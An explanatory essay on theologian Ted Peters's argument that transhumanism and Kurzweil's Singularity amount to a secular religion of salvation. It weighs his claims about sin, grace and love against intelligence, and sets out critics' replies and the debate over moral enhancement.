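# Ted Peters on the Singularity and superintelligence as secular eschatology

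## Who Ted Peters is and what he is arguing against

Ted Peters (born 1941) is an American Lutheran theologian who writes about science and technology. Since at least 2009 he has written about transhumanism, a movement that aims to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing, death and bounded intelligence. Peters argues that the movement's largest hopes, for minds far above the human level and for an end to death, are religious hopes in secular form. In his view, transhumanists expect technology to deliver what Christians call salvation, without God. He calls these hopes unrealistic, and he intends that criticism for everyone, including people who never go to church.

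### Life and work

Peters grew up in Michigan, where his father was an automotive engineer for General Motors. In *Theology in Cyberspace with Ted Peters (Part 1)*, an episode of the podcast Hunger for Wholeness, he remembered his father going to his design board every morning and inventing things that had never existed before. His *Curriculum Vitae* (2022) lists a divinity degree from a Lutheran seminary in Ohio, two years as a pastor in Chicago and a doctorate from the University of Chicago in 1973. His doctoral committee included Langdon Gilkey, a student of Reinhold Niebuhr, the American theologian who lost his faith in technological progress between the two world wars. Peters often mentions Niebuhr when he writes about machines.

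Peters moved to Berkeley in 1978 to join Pacific Lutheran Theological Seminary and the Graduate Theological Union, where he is now an emeritus professor. His field is systematic theology, which tries to set out all of Christian teaching as one connected account. He edits the journal *Theology and Science* with Robert John Russell. He also edited *Religious Transhumanism and Its Critics* (2022), with the geneticist Arvin Gouw and the bioethicist Brian Patrick Green, and *The Promise and Peril of AI and IA* (2025).

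Peters has seen some of this technology up close. In the early 1990s he led a project, funded by the US National Institutes of Health, on the theological questions raised by mapping the human genome. From 1998 to 2002 he sat on the ethics board of Geron, a stem cell company. In a talk to transhumanists, *The Future of Transhumanism as a New Religious Movement*, he said he had "seen this one before", recalling that Geron's founder, Michael West, had wanted to use stem cells to defeat death altogether. Most of the company's scientists settled for the smaller goal of good health until about age 120, followed by a quick death.

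Peters has also long looked for religion in unlikely places. He published a book on flying saucers and religion in 1977 and one on New Age movements in 1991, well before he turned to superintelligence. A sceptical reader may wonder whether he would find a hidden faith wherever he looked, but he also learned from this work what scholars of new religions look for.

### The words he uses

*Eschatology* is teaching about the final destiny of people and the world. Peters bases his own on two Latin words for the future, which he explains in *H+ 2* (2022), a column for the religion website Patheos. *Futurum* is the future that people make by improving, step by step, on what the past has left them. In the talk to transhumanists, his example is his father designing new hood latches for cars. All technology, however advanced, belongs to futurum. *Adventus* is the future that comes from God and that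 nobody can build, and it includes the resurrection of the dead.

*Soteriology* is teaching about salvation, meaning what is wrong with human beings and what puts it right. If it gets the problem wrong, it will get the remedy wrong too. Peters says the problem is *sin*, by which he means a condition of estrangement from God and neighbour rather than a misdeed. Its root is in the will, not in ignorance, since people can know everything they need to know and still choose to do harm. The remedy is *grace*, God's unearned gift of forgiveness and renewal, which people cannot produce for themselves. For Peters the highest good is *agape*, self-giving love of God and neighbour, which he ranks above intelligence.

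He calls his writing on technology *public theology*, meaning theology addressed to the whole society, not only the church. He usually describes it as "conceived in the church, reflected on critically in the academy" and then offered to the wider culture for the common good. He gives the public theologian two jobs, to clarify what people are talking about and to help construct a worldview. A theologian who addresses everybody has to give reasons that can make sense to people who do not believe in grace, but Peters moves between church and secular audiences in his essays without always saying so.

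The other vocabulary comes from the transhumanists, who often call their movement H+, for "Humanity Plus". In *The Ebullient Transhumanist and the Sober Theologian*, Peters (2019) takes his definition from the philosopher Max More, who regards human nature as one point on an evolutionary path, with no special claim on anyone's loyalty. The *posthuman* is the being that transhumanists expect to succeed present-day humans. In his Patheos column, Peters conveys the scale of the change with a list from the philosopher Nick Bostrom: more than a trillion people, a life expectancy above 500 years, and a large share of the population with mental capacities more than two standard deviations above the present human maximum. Some transhumanists expect to live that long in repaired bodies, which Peters calls radical life extension. Others hope to copy the mind into a computer, which he calls cybernetic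 immortality.

Transhumanism differs from *posthumanism*, an academic school with a similar name. In *Religious Transhumanism 10* (2023), another Patheos column, Peters explains that posthumanists want to put the mind back into the body and its natural surroundings, while transhumanists prize a rational mind that might do without a body. He concludes, with some surprise, that of the two groups, the transhumanists are the humanists.

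*Superintelligence* is intelligence far above the human level, in a machine or in an enhanced human. *Intelligence amplification* (IA) means raising human intelligence by technical means such as brain implants. Peters imagines a chip that gives its owner the whole of Wikipedia, with daily updates by satellite, but he notes that access to more information may not amount to more intelligence. The *Singularity* is the expected threshold after which self-improving machine intelligence directs further development. People would build a machine more intelligent than themselves, that machine would build a better one, and so on until humans no longer directed development. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, the Singularity's best-known proponent, dates it to about 2045.

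In 2019 Peters doubted that machines were anywhere near superintelligence. He wrote that no computer could handle words whose meaning depends on context, but language models now do so routinely. His main argument does not depend on this claim, because it concerns what superintelligence could do for human beings if it arrived.

### The thesis

Peters calls transhumanism a "disguised religion" that offers "techno-salvation". On his account, transhumanists see the human problem as a lack of intelligence and years, and they look to the Singularity to solve it as believers look to a redeemer. Peters thinks this diagnosis is wrong. In his view, sin estranges people from God and from one another, people with a bad will can use greater intelligence badly, and only grace changes the will. He therefore thinks transhumanism promises more than it can deliver and is likely to disappoint people who stake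 their deepest hopes on it.

The view Peters attacks is often called "secular eschatology". That is a fair summary, but the phrase comes from the biographical note beside his talk on the Mormon Transhumanist Association's website. Peters himself writes of a "utopian eschatology" in the 2019 essay and a "technological eschatology" in a newsletter post, *Technological Salvation?* (2025).

Peters has varied in how literally he means the word "religion". When he asked whether transhumanism is a religion, he answered "yes and no". He considered it religious in that it looks for something beyond the present, finds it in the future of evolution, and may ask people to give up the human race for the sake of more intelligent descendants. But it has no guru at its centre and hardly any worship. His general criteria for a religion, drawn from the history of religions, were a concern with what is ultimate,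 a view that takes in everything, and a link between a person's inner life and the cosmos.

By 2019 Peters had dropped the "no". He wrote that transhumanism needs no religion added to it because it "is already religious", and he listed its parts: a purpose at work in evolution, a doctrine of progress, trust in the saving power of intelligence, and an immortal posthuman at the end of the story. The two answers are compatible, since the talk also measured the movement against organised sects. But criteria this broad would also make many political movements religious. Peters comes close to granting this. On Hunger for Wholeness he called transhumanist utopianism a technological version of the political utopianism of the past.

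### A sympathizer on the train

Peters has both attacked transhumanism and expressed sympathy for it. He has compared the movement with the Tower of Babel and with a wolf in sheep's clothing, and on his web page *Religious Transhumanism Resources* (2022) he likens believers who embrace it to a bank manager who welcomes the robbers in. In a 2020 statement for a website where people declare themselves transhuman, he described himself as "a transhumanist sympathizer who incorporates H+ with a critical eye". He applauded the movement for imagining a better future and working towards it, but cautioned that human evil might turn the technology to destruction long before any utopia could begin.

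Peters's sympathy for transhumanists goes beyond politeness. The 2019 essay cites Hank Pellissier as an example of a compassionate transhumanist. Pellissier's charity, the Brighter Brains Institute, supports schooling and medical care for poor children in several countries, and Peters has sat on its board since 2014, according to his CV. In his talk, Peters told the transhumanists that he would bet against their utopia but hoped they would "give it their best shot", because the by-products might be better therapies for everybody else. In *Religious Transhumanism 9* (2023), he asks theologians for a critique of the movement, "not categorical rejection".

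Peters's favourite image for this position presents transhumanism as a fast train leaving the station for enhancement, superintelligence and very long life, with the posthuman as its last stop. Some religious people have bought tickets, among them an evangelical Christian, a Buddhist, a Unitarian Universalist and a Mormon. A Jewish scholar and a Lutheran refuse to travel because they see the fragile human body as a gift from God. A Roman Catholic and a Methodist are still fumbling with their wallets. In the Patheos column, the public theologian boards "tentatively", with one foot still tapping the platform, and asks how far to ride.

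In *Christian Transhumanism and Transhumanist Christianity*, Peters (2024) comes closest to saying how far Christians should follow transhumanism. He largely endorses the "moderate" transhumanism of the German philosopher Benedikt Paul Göcke, who would let technology extend human capacities as long as people remain free moral agents, but would not let it replace human beings with something else. Peters adds that Göcke pays too little attention to sin.

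Peters is less settled about what to call religious transhumanists. The same essay says that "Christian transhumanism" does not and could not exist, since the movement's core beliefs may contradict Christian ones. It proposes "Transhumanist Christianity" instead, so that Christians choose which technologies to adopt according to their mission. Two years earlier, Peters had found religious transhumanism "superfluous if not diversionary" for anyone who hopes for the resurrection. He seems to have warmed to religious transhumanists over time, while his view of transhumanism's goal has stayed the same.

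### The main essays

- **2019:** *The Ebullient Transhumanist and the Sober Theologian* asks whether the religion of transhumanism is a healthy one.
- **2019:** *Boarding the Transhumanist Train*, a chapter in a handbook of the movement, asks how far a Christian should ride.
- **2022:** *Will Superintelligence Lead to Spiritual Enhancement?* asks whether greater intelligence would bring people closer to holiness.
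- **2022:** *Homo Deus or Frankenstein's Monster?* opens *Religious Transhumanism and Its Critics*, a volume that asks why anyone would want a religious transhumanism.
- **2024:** *Christian Transhumanism and Transhumanist Christianity* asks what a Christian form of the movement might look like.
- **2025:** *Machine Intelligence, Artificial General Intelligence, Super-Intelligence, and Human Dignity* asks what intelligent machines mean for the worth of persons.
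- **2025–2026:** the newsletter series *Technological Salvation?*, including its fourth part, asks whether people should put their trust in technology, in God or in both.
- **2026:** a series of debates, among them *Debating AI, Post-Humanity, and Carolina Sanz de la Fuente*, asks whether society should grant dignity to a superintelligent posthuman.

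## Kurzweil's Singularity as a story of salvation

Peters quotes Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) throughout his 2019 essay. Kurzweil took the word "singularity" from physics. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* (2006), he explained that he meant the edge of a black hole, past which an outsider can hardly see, not a point where anything becomes infinite.

The forecast rests on what Kurzweil calls the law of accelerating returns, which holds that each invention helps people make the next one sooner, so change keeps speeding up. According to *The Singularity and the Rapture*, by the theologian Ronald Cole-Turner (2012), Kurzweil divides the history of the universe into six epochs and puts the Singularity at the end of the fifth. In the sixth, intelligence spreads out from Earth and reorganises matter to compute as well as it can, until the whole universe is intelligent.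 Peters is interested in the parts of this account that go well beyond a forecast about computers.

### The parallels

Peters draws parallels between Kurzweil's Singularity and the Christian story of salvation throughout the essay, rather than in one list. Christians believe in providence, God's guidance of history towards a good end. Kurzweil similarly writes that the universe and human lives share a purpose, "to move toward greater intelligence and knowledge". In his talk to transhumanists, Peters called this "a whopper of an assumption". In Kurzweil's story, slow brains and bodies that wear out take the place of the fall, and the Singularity takes the place of the redeemer.

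The essay describes two technological answers to death: repairing the body and uploading the mind. The gerontologist Aubrey de Grey expects treatments for ageing to improve faster than patients grow old, so that the average person could live at least 1,000 years. Kurzweil is just as confident: "We have the means right now to live long enough to live forever." Uploading means scanning a brain closely enough to run it on a computer, with its owner's personality, memory and skills intact. Christians hope for resurrection rather than repair or uploading.

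Kurzweil's story ends in something like the kingdom of God. He expects nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) to clean up the environment and help end hunger and poverty. Peters calls this "an ebullient, high-minded, and noble vision".

Some of the parallels are closer than others. The promises about death and want match closely. The redeemer is a looser match, since Christ is a person who acts out of love and the Singularity is an event that follows once machines are good enough. Providence is the weakest parallel, because it requires someone to exercise it. Cole-Turner points out that the godlike intelligence in Kurzweil's account appears only at the end, "as much an effect as a cause".

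### Other scholars on the resemblance

Cole-Turner compares Kurzweil with Hal Lindsey, the American evangelical who co-wrote the best-seller *The Late Great Planet Earth* (1970). Lindsey expected Christ to lift believers off the earth in the "Rapture". Seven years of tribulation would follow, then a thousand years of peace, and then Christ would take apart the atoms of the galaxy and reassemble them as a new heaven and earth. Lindsey and Kurzweil agree that the great changes will come within a generation, that they will come in stages, and that people can know the stages in advance. Kurzweil also discusses something like the Rapture, a speculation called "transcension" in which an advanced civilisation creates a new universe and leaves this one. But in Lindsey's scheme human beings hardly affect the outcome and technology makes things worse, whereas in Kurzweil's people build the machines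 that take over.

Both men also set a timetable. Lindsey allowed about forty years from the founding of Israel in 1948, and those years passed without a Rapture. Cole-Turner observes that believers whose date has passed tend to keep their faith and revise the schedule, as the first Christians did. Kurzweil has not yet had to revise his, and his sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), keeps the date of 2045. Because his forecast has a date, it can publicly fail, unlike most religious doctrines.

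In *Transhumanism as a Secularist Faith*, Hava Tirosh-Samuelson (2012) distinguishes the movement's effort to enhance people now, which she finds "straightforwardly secular", from its hope of immortality in computers, which she finds full of religious themes. Her reading has some historical support, since the biologist Julian Huxley, whom she credits with coining the word "transhumanism" in 1957, had published a book called *Religion without Revelation* thirty years earlier. She admits that whether transhumanism counts as religious depends on how one defines religion. She also reads the evidence differently from Peters, who could find no guru in the movement, and describes Kurzweil as a charismatic leader who cultivates a personal cult.

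In *A Better Life Through Information Technology?*, Michael DeLashmutt (2006) suggests that people come to place this much hope in a tool when awe at what it can do makes them lose sight of the people who made it and the need it was meant to serve. He calls the result "techno-theology", in which people rest their hopes for a better life and for human destiny on technology. This is a useful addition to Peters, who says more about the faith itself than about how people come to hold it.

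The history of the idea of progress does not divide as cleanly into religious and secular thought as words such as "disguised" assume. Joseph Priestley, the eighteenth-century English chemist and minister, saw scientific progress as part of God's plan, so for him the religious and secular ideas were not separate. The German philosopher Hans Blumenberg, by contrast, argued in the 1960s that the modern idea of progress had its own origins, and that calling it secularised salvation implied it had been wrongly taken from religion.

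### The charge of Gnosticism

More specifically, Peters calls Kurzweil's kind of salvation Gnosticism, after a family of ancient teachings. He uses the church historian Jaroslav Pelikan's definition of Gnosticism as "a system which taught the cosmic redemption of the spirit through knowledge".

Peters first asks whether a movement's view of human beings fits its view of salvation. The two fit in Gnosticism, which holds that people are estranged because they are ignorant, so knowledge will cure them. In this view, each person carries a smothered spark from a realm of light, and a redeemer brings secret knowledge to free it. In Peters's account of the Singularity, intelligence, the capacity for knowledge, replaces knowledge itself. Human intelligence becomes the spark and the Singularity becomes the redeemer. He grants that this version is as coherent as the Gnostic one, but he rejects it because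 he thinks the human fault lies in the will, which a cure for ignorance would not correct.

In the talk, Peters also said that transhumanists remind him of Plato, the Gnostics and Hinduism when they describe biology as something people need to be freed from. Uploading seems to him a digital form of the old division between body and soul, and he joked about a surgical operation that would pull out the soul and send it to heaven.

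"Redemption through knowledge" and "cosmic" suit Kurzweil, but "spirit" fits him poorly. Many Gnostics thought the material world was badly made and wanted to escape it, whereas Kurzweil wants to rebuild it so that matter can think. He also predicts, in a passage Tirosh-Samuelson quotes, that uploaded people "will continue to have human bodies", which they could reshape at will. Some of these bodies would be virtual, and others would be physical swarms of tiny robots. Peters partly acknowledges this when he writes that machines would serve as new bodies, but he still calls this life "disembodied".

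The comparison with the soul has a similar weakness. Descartes thought the soul could exist without matter, but an uploaded mind could not. Peters himself told his audience that it would last only as long as somebody kept it plugged in and backed up. The Gnostic label describes Kurzweil's priorities, with intelligence at the top, better than it describes his view of what a person is.

### Evolution with a destination

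Peters also objects that Kurzweil treats evolution as if it had a goal. Kurzweil sees technology as continuing biological evolution, and both as moving towards greater intelligence. Peters thinks this built-in goal makes the forecast feel guaranteed. He points out that Kurzweil calls human-level artificial intelligence "inevitable" and writes that it will "necessarily" soar past that level. Simon Young, another transhumanist writer, calls the further evolution of humanity through biotechnology "not only possible, but inevitable".

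In the talk, Peters answered that evolutionary biologists are nearly unanimous that evolution has no direction. He cited Francisco Ayala, for whom the only measure is reproductive success. By that measure, beetles and ants do better than people, and cockroaches will still be breeding when humans are gone. Peters does not deny that technology progresses, but he thinks it is a mistake to see two or three centuries of improving machines and read the same pattern into nature.

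A reader can accept this without any theology, and it counts against Kurzweil's claim about the purpose of the universe. It counts less against his forecast. In the passage where he uses the words "inevitable" and "necessarily", his reasons come from engineering: research on the brain, better algorithms, faster computers, and the speed and memory that machines already have. Those reasons could hold even if the universe had no purpose.

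The forecast depends on the exponential curve, so a critic of the forecast has to challenge the curve. The historian Michael Bess does this in *Appendix L*, arguing that exponential growth cannot continue in practice and that Kurzweil's ever-shorter doublings soon lead to absurdity. Kurzweil has answered a different group of critics, those who say that computers cannot do certain things. At a conference covered by The New Atlantis (2009), he listed things that such critics had once ruled out and that computers could now do. Peters's 2019 remark about words that depend on context would fit on a later version of that list.

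It is also unclear how many transhumanists share Kurzweil's certainty. Max More's definition in Metanexus' *H+: True Transhumanism* refers only to the "possibility and desirability" of improving the human condition. James Hughes, another transhumanist, concedes in an article for IEET, a think tank close to the movement, that science supports uncertainty rather than historical inevitability, and he describes his colleagues as torn between the two. Max More goes further and denies that evolution has any final goal, though Seth Villegas (2023) argues in *The Desire to Upload* that digital immortality still works as an endpoint for the movement.

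### A future that people make and a future that God gives

Peters does not welcome Kurzweil's vision, though it closely resembles his own hope, because the two futures come from different sources. Everything Kurzweil expects is *futurum*, while the Christian hope is for *adventus*. In the 2019 essay, Peters makes this contrast in terms of God's promise, without the Latin. In the Patheos column, he gives more detail. God's future cancels the evil in history, keeps what was wholesome and transforms the whole creation, with the resurrection of Jesus as its model.

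Peters adds that adventus is already at work, loosening the past's hold on people at every moment so that they can make something new. On this view, Kurzweil's inventions also depend on God. This makes adventus very hard to test, because no invention could count against it.

Peters takes a warning from Reinhold Niebuhr, who held against utopians that the completion of history "lies beyond the conditions of the temporal process", and against those who care only for the next world that this completion fulfils history rather than discarding it. Peters therefore wants visions of utopia to spur moral change, as long as people remember what they cannot do without grace. Gilkey passed on to Peters the lesson of Niebuhr's generation that every advance in technology permits an equal advance in the power to destroy.

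The difference is sharpest over death. Peters finds it curious that theologians are hanging on to their bodies just when transhumanists are ready to drop theirs. He quotes the Catholic theologian Terence Nichols, who says that eternal life comes through death and after it, as God's gift, and never by putting death off. He also quotes three reasons from Benedikt Paul Göcke for calling endless life in this world "theologically irrelevant":

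- An enhanced body that never aged could still be killed.
- The universe will eventually run down to a state in which nothing can live.
- What counts before God is how well a person lives, not for how long.

Kurzweil partly answers the first two reasons. An uploaded mind could have backups, and he speculates that future intelligence might create and colonise other universes. The third reason is the important one for Peters. But if the length of a life has no bearing on salvation, then a longer life does not compete with resurrection, and a Christian could accept it as good medicine. Peters seems content with that. He cites research suggesting that doctors may be able to intervene in ageing, and he thanks transhumanists for whatever they achieve. He objects to people who mistake the medicine for redemption, and DeLashmutt also distinguishes the two.

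Christian views about the body are less uniform than Peters suggests. Cole-Turner notes that the Catholic Catechism and the evangelical writer Rob Bell both say the dead wait in heaven without bodies until the resurrection. He says most biblical scholars consider this dualism unbiblical. Many churchgoers may therefore be closer to Kurzweil than to Peters on this point.

Adventus is no alternative for a reader who does not believe in God. The philosopher Russell Blackford, an outspoken atheist, made this point in Metanexus' *H+: Trite Truths About Technology*, a reply to an earlier essay in which Peters used the same contrast. He wrote that nobody has ever observed a change of that kind. Villegas, writing from a friendlier position, concludes that Christian theology and transhumanism really conflict over how far God intervenes in history. Christians who doubt that God intervenes may disagree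 with transhumanists less than Peters does.

### Resemblance is not refutation

Even if every parallel with salvation held, Kurzweil's forecast could still be true. People told stories about flying long before they built working aeroplanes.

Peters also can't easily use the resemblance to religion as an argument against Kurzweil. An atheist can argue that the Singularity resembles religion, that religion is wishful thinking, and that the Singularity probably is too. Peters believes in Christian salvation, so he needs a further premise, that only God can provide what Christians and Kurzweil both hope for.

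Kurzweil himself is fairly relaxed about the charge. In Edge's *One Half of an Argument*, a reply to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, he argued that science cannot measure another being's experience, which leaves "a critical role for philosophy, which we sometimes call religion". This concession covers consciousness but not salvation. The Mormon transhumanist Lincoln Cannon (2014), in *Ray Kurzweil and the Postsecularization Hypothesis*, thinks that Kurzweil chose religious language deliberately and became a leading futurist by using it. He points to the title of an earlier book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. If Cannon is right, "disguised" does not describe Kurzweil's religion well. Other enthusiasts resent the comparison with religion. The pseudonymous blogger Singularity Utopia (2011), in *Will the “Geek Rapture” Nonsense Ever Stop?*, calls the Singularity the opposite of religion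 because it relies on confidence in human powers, not supernatural ones.

Blackford thinks Peters's earlier essay leaves a premise unstated. In his reconstruction, Peters reasons that anyone who expects the future to grow out of the present must believe in progress, that belief in progress is naive, and that transhumanists are therefore naive. Blackford rejects the first step because people can expect technology to transform the world through ordinary causes and still fear the result. He adds that transhumanists know some people will misuse new technology. In a post for IEET, he argues that a transhumanist could hold Peters's general position, so it cannot be a critique of transhumanism. Peters's later description of himself as a transhumanist sympathizer tends to support this point.

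Blackford's reply works against the argument from progress, but it does not settle the matter, because Peters has another premise available. He could accept Kurzweil's predictions about the date, the machines and the thousand-year lives and still deny that they would bring salvation, if the human fault lies in the will and greater intelligence cannot correct it.

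## Whether amplified intelligence can change the human will

A brain implant offers a simple test of that premise. In *Is AI a Shortcut to Virtue?* (2023), a Patheos column he first posted in November 2021, Peters imagines a chip that holds all of Wikipedia and lets its owner write down complex physics formulas and recite the whole Gospel of Mark by heart. He asks whether such a device could make her more moral or more holy. He answers that she is on her own when she has to weigh a choice, make it and act on it.

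### The argument from sin and grace

Peters does not number his premises, but his argument in the 2019 essay and the later pieces comes to this:

1. Estrangement from God and neighbour comes from the will, not from a lack of knowledge.
2. Intelligence helps people reach their goals but does not supply the goals.
3. Greater intelligence therefore increases people's power to do good and to do harm.
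4. Only divine grace can heal the will.

If all four hold, no implant can save anyone.

People often do wrong even when they know better, and one can see this without theology. In his talk to transhumanists, Peters gave the examples of graffiti and computer viruses, which make other people miserable and benefit no one. Peters reported Kurzweil's answer to viruses, which is that well-meaning programmers will have to stay smarter than the people who write them. He took this as an admission that human nature will not change. In *Technological Salvation?* he also cites in support the science writer Adam Becker, who has no doctrine of sin but thinks that global warming, inequality and the threat of nuclear war do not come from a lack of technology. However, Becker blames the way societies settle their disputes rather than a fault in every human will, and his remedy is political.

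Peters's argument becomes theological when he says that people are estranged from God and traces the trouble to the will alone. But much suffering has come from ignorance. In the 1840s, many well-meaning doctors carried infections from the autopsy room to the maternity ward because they knew nothing about germs. Peters can reply that this was misfortune, not estrangement. That reply protects his premise, but it means his argument doesn't cover much of the suffering that transhumanists want to end.

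The claim that intelligence supplies means and not ends has a long secular history that includes David Hume's view that reason serves the passions. Peters finds support in Nick Bostrom, who writes of trying to "give" an artificial intelligence a goal, which implies that the goal has to come from somewhere else. Peters concludes in the 2024 article that people will always need something like a religious commitment to rank their goals. A secular reader can accept the rest of the argument and call this commitment moral instead. In *AI and Sin*, another Patheos column, Peters applies the same idea to laziness, arguing that AI gives slothful people a new way to be slothful but does not create sloth.

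The main rival to this view goes back to Socrates, who thought that nobody does wrong knowingly. If he was right, a person who fully understood the good would do it, and more intelligence might well make better people. Few philosophers now hold so strong a view, but intelligence can still change a person's goals a little, for example when they notice that a prejudice rests on a false belief and give it up.

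One of Peters's own examples suggests that the chip can influence its owner's decisions, although, as he says, it cannot make them for her. He imagines a tyrant who seizes the satellite that updates the chip and fills her head with fake news and conspiracy theories. This is frightening only if the chip's information affects her decisions. If false information can make them worse, accurate information could make some of them better.

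The claim about power is the easiest to accept, at least in its balanced form. In the 2019 essay, Peters sometimes states it more strongly, saying that advanced intelligence would "only" create more opportunity for exploitation and violence. His premises don't support the "only". Greater intelligence would help doctors as well as poisoners, and whether the harm outweighs the good depends on how people use it.

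The last premise is theological. It holds that the will cannot repair itself and that God can repair it. An atheist might accept the first claim and conclude that nothing can repair the will.

### Why love ranks above intelligence

In *Will Superintelligence Lead to Spiritual Enhancement?* (2022), Peters asks whether intelligence or love is the highest good. He begins with a passage in which Bostrom imagines superintelligent beings who are "autopotent", meaning they understand themselves completely and can put themselves into any inner state they choose. This power is far greater than any a chip would give, but it leaves open which state they ought to choose, and Peters thinks only love can settle that.

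Peters uses "love" to mean agape, which he takes from the First Letter of John, where God's commandment is to believe in Jesus Christ and to love one another. He adds compassion, care for the common good and kenosis, a Greek word for emptying oneself for somebody else's sake. In the abstract of an earlier article, *Artificial Intelligence versus Agape Love* (2019), he says that agape, not rational intelligence, "tells us how to live a godly life".

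Peters draws on the Danish Lutheran thinker Knud Ejler Løgstrup, author of *The Ethical Demand* (1956). Løgstrup started from the idea that whenever one person trusts another, even in a short conversation, she puts part of her life in the other's hands. This creates a demand that the other use that power for her good, not his own. The demand is one-sided, because he cannot ask for anything in return. Peters sees a parallel in the theologian Daekyung Jung, who finds transhumanism self-centred even in its idea of knowledge and wants people to understand each being through its surroundings and history.

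Løgstrup also called the demand silent, meaning that it gives no instructions. Each person has to work out what would help, which takes insight and imagination. Løgstrup therefore gives intelligence a larger role than Peters tends to. In 2019 Peters wrote that more love brings more compassion, peace and harmony, whatever the level of intelligence. But love may well deserve to rank above intelligence and still depend on knowledge to do any good, since a devoted parent can give a sick child the wrong medicine.

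Peters also discusses the confusion of the penultimate with the ultimate. He draws on Langdon Gilkey and Gilkey's teacher Paul Tillich, for whom idolatry meant treating a limited good as though it were the ultimate one. On this view, intelligence, health and long life are real goods, but they do damage when people expect from them what only God can give. A secular reader can accept part of this, since people do ruin themselves for money or a career. The further claim that only God can safely come first requires religious belief.

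At least one transhumanist shares Peters's view that love comes first. In his talk, Peters described meeting Jim Ledford, a Christian transhumanist who had already put love where other transhumanists put intelligence. Peters summed up Ledford's view as saying that it would be better to be a stupid lover than an intelligent warmonger.

### Moral enhancement

The Wikipedia chip is easy to criticize because hardly anyone thinks that facts make people kind. Peters's own account of intelligence in the 2022 essay is much broader and includes self-reflection, sound judgment and theory of mind, which is the ability to grasp what others think and feel. A device that improved these abilities would bear more closely on a person's moral life. Moral enhancement would bear on it more closely still, since its supporters want to change dispositions such as empathy and fairness directly.

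The philosopher Mark Walker proposed one version, the Genetic Virtue Project, in 2009. Walker reasoned that because people inherit some of their personality, genes must have some influence on traits such as honesty and care for others. Scientists could look for those genes, and parents could use the results when they have children. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu think that it is easier to harm people than to help them, that technology now allows a few people to kill a great many, and that moral education has probably not kept up. They argue that raising intelligence alone would make matters worse, so they want research into biological ways of making people more altruistic and more just.

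Persson and Savulescu therefore agree with Peters, without relying on theology, about the harm intelligence can do when misused, but they look to medicine rather than grace for a remedy. This exposes a gap in Peters's argument. The premises he shares with secular readers support the conclusion that more intelligence is not enough, but they do not show that only grace could supply what is missing.

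When Peters took questions after his talk, a listener suggested that malice starts in brain chemistry and that people could eventually correct it. Peters replied with Socrates, who expected his soul to be free of the body's temptations after death, and asked whether Kurzweil hoped for something similar from uploading. The listener answered that uploaded minds might be as nasty as ever. The discussion then moved on, and Peters never said whether changing the brain could reduce malice in people who have not been uploaded.

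Traits like honesty would be hard to engineer because they depend on a great many genes, most of them with tiny effects. Veljko Dubljević and Eric Racine, whom Peters cites in the 2022 essay, reviewed the evidence on drugs and brain stimulation in 2017 and concluded that moral enhancement was not feasible in the near future. The geneticist and theologian Arvin Gouw rejects Walker's project as both bad science and bad theology and, in Peters's summary, calls it a "crass Pelagian attempt to fool God". Pelagius was an early fifth-century monk who taught that people can choose the good by their own powers. Augustine argued against him that the will needs God's help first.

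Peters's own objection, which would apply even if the science worked, is that virtue requires a person's own decision, which neither a gene nor a chip can supply. With practice, the decision becomes a habit that no longer requires thought. He had asked specialists in Catholic spirituality, Eastern Orthodox spirituality and Lutheran ethics whether any such technology could lead to virtue or holiness, and all of them said no. The 2022 essay cites two articles on the genetic question, by the Catholic ethicist Lisa Fullam and the Orthodox biologist Gayle Woloschak. Fullam distinguishes engineered traits from virtuous living. For instance, a gene might give a child a calm temperament, but the child would still have to learn when to be patient and when to be angry.

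Persson and Savulescu argue that using a drug to increase sympathy need not take away a person's freedom. Some people are kind by temperament, and nobody thinks this makes their kindness less free. A person whose sympathy came partly from a drug could likewise see a reason to help and act on it.

Peters could make a deeper objection, which also applies to Bostrom's autopotent beings. If the will needs healing, that same will decides whether to take the treatment and which traits to strengthen. A selfish person may prefer to become more charming rather than less selfish. Parents would be choosing for their children, and Peters quotes the philosopher Michael Sandel, who wants parents to accept children as gifts, not as products of their ambition.

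This objection is strong against anyone who expects enhancement to rescue people who do not want to be rescued. It is weaker in ordinary cases, because most people's wills are divided. Some heavy drinkers who want to stop take disulfiram, a drug that makes them ill if they drink, to help them resist their desire for alcohol. To rule out moral enhancement altogether, Peters would have to make the theological claim either that no part of the will is sound enough to make a start, or that no change of temperament could produce the love of God he has in mind.

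### Grace and the decision to act well

Peters's statements about the will are in tension. In 2019 he wrote that only divine grace can transform it. But in the column on virtue, he says the implant cannot supply "our choice". He says much the same in the 2022 essay, and in the 2024 article he writes that a better world will depend on "good decisions made by free will". Taken alone, these later statements sound a little Pelagian. This is awkward because Peters calls the original transhumanist view of salvation "inescapably Pelagian" in *Religious Transhumanism 9*.

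A doctrine of grace that enables the will can reconcile most of this. Augustine taught that grace frees a person to choose the good, so the choice is her own even though the ability to make it is a gift. Peters says something similar in the column, where the Holy Spirit works from within to "empower our will to choose compassion". On this reading, grace makes it possible for a person to choose well, and the implant lacks that element of choice.

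Peters writes in the column that people must decide to love God and neighbour, and must rely on the Spirit to free them from the impulses that hold them back, but he is less clear about which comes first. The sentence from 2019 still holds if the Spirit has to free people before they can decide, but if they decide first and the Spirit then helps, Peters has conceded much of Pelagius's position.

Peters's own church has another way of reconciling the two. According to the Augsburg Confession of 1530, the basic Lutheran statement of faith, people have some freedom to lead outwardly decent lives, which the Confession calls civil righteousness, but they cannot love and trust God without the Holy Spirit. Free decisions could then improve the world, while only grace mends the relationship with God. But peace, fair laws and an end to hunger belong to civil righteousness, so people could pursue them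 without grace, and technology might help. Peters's argument would then count against the hope of salvation through technology, but much less against the hope of a better society.

Peters's objection to moral enhancement faces a further difficulty. If the Spirit can strengthen the will from inside and leave the choice free, he needs a reason why a drug could not do the same. Theologians answer that God, as creator, is the source of human freedom and so does not compete with it, whereas a drug is one more cause inside the world. This will satisfy many believers, but it gives an atheist no reason to treat the drug differently from a good upbringing.

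### Technology as a means of grace

Religious transhumanists can accept that people need grace and still see technology as part of it. Lincoln Cannon, a founder of the Mormon Transhumanist Association, told Peters in *Religious Transhumanism 5* (2023) that believers should see the grace of God in what religion and technology can do together, and that they have a duty to make ethical use of every means that grace provides. In *Response to Cris Putnam on Christian Transhumanism* (2011), Cannon compared resurrection to missionary work. He argued that the Bible promises Christ will bring the gospel to the world, yet Christians do not wait for Jesus to do all the preaching. He sees no reason why the work of resurrection must be different.

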